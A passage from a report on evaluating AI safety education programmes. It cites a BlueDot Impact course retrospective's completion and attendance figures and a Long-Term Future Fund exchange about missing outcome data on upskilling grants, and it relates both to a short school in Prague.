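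A simpler report is also possible. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, published one less than a month after an alignment course that ran from June to October 2024. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 50% of participants completed a project, up from 36% on the March course, and that the share of submitted projects rated as high-quality rose from 42% to 56%. He also reported that attendance at the eighth session fell from 71% to 67%, perhaps because a new session had made the course a week longer.

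These figures cover what people did during the course, not their later careers, and they don't show what people would have done without it. Donors can still use them to see whether a course is improving. A four-day school with little time for independent research has no comparable projects to count, but its organisers could publish the number of applicants and attendees and ask people a year later what they had done differently.

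The Long-Term Future Fund had a similar gap in its knowledge of upskilling grants, which pay individuals to learn skills for work on existential risk. In 2023 a reader asked what fraction of recipients were doing useful work several years later. A fund manager replied that nothing was public. The fund had made some quick internal assessments and thought the grants were often fairly useful for speeding people up and getting them into valuable work. It was also evaluating past grants, and the manager hoped to share more concrete data within a few months, though there was no date for full publication.

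The manager added that the fund had little long-term data because it had been making such grants for only one or two years. The reader pointed out a $10,000 one from early 2019. The manager acknowledged the mistake, said the fund had only more recently begun making them in large numbers, and promised to tell the evaluators about the early ones. To reduce bias, the fund was trying to have outside groups do most of the evaluation, although these groups would probably still come from within effective altruism. Another commenter said that they and other grantmakers would be extremely interested in the results, which would affect how readily they recommended this route into the field.

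No published result of that work appears to cover the Prague school or similar events. Findings about upskilling grants would also be a poor guide to the school. Those grants can pay for months of study by one person, whose name the fund knows and whose later career it can look up. The school lasts four days, and the organisers choose the participants and hold their names, so any evaluation would need the organisers' help.
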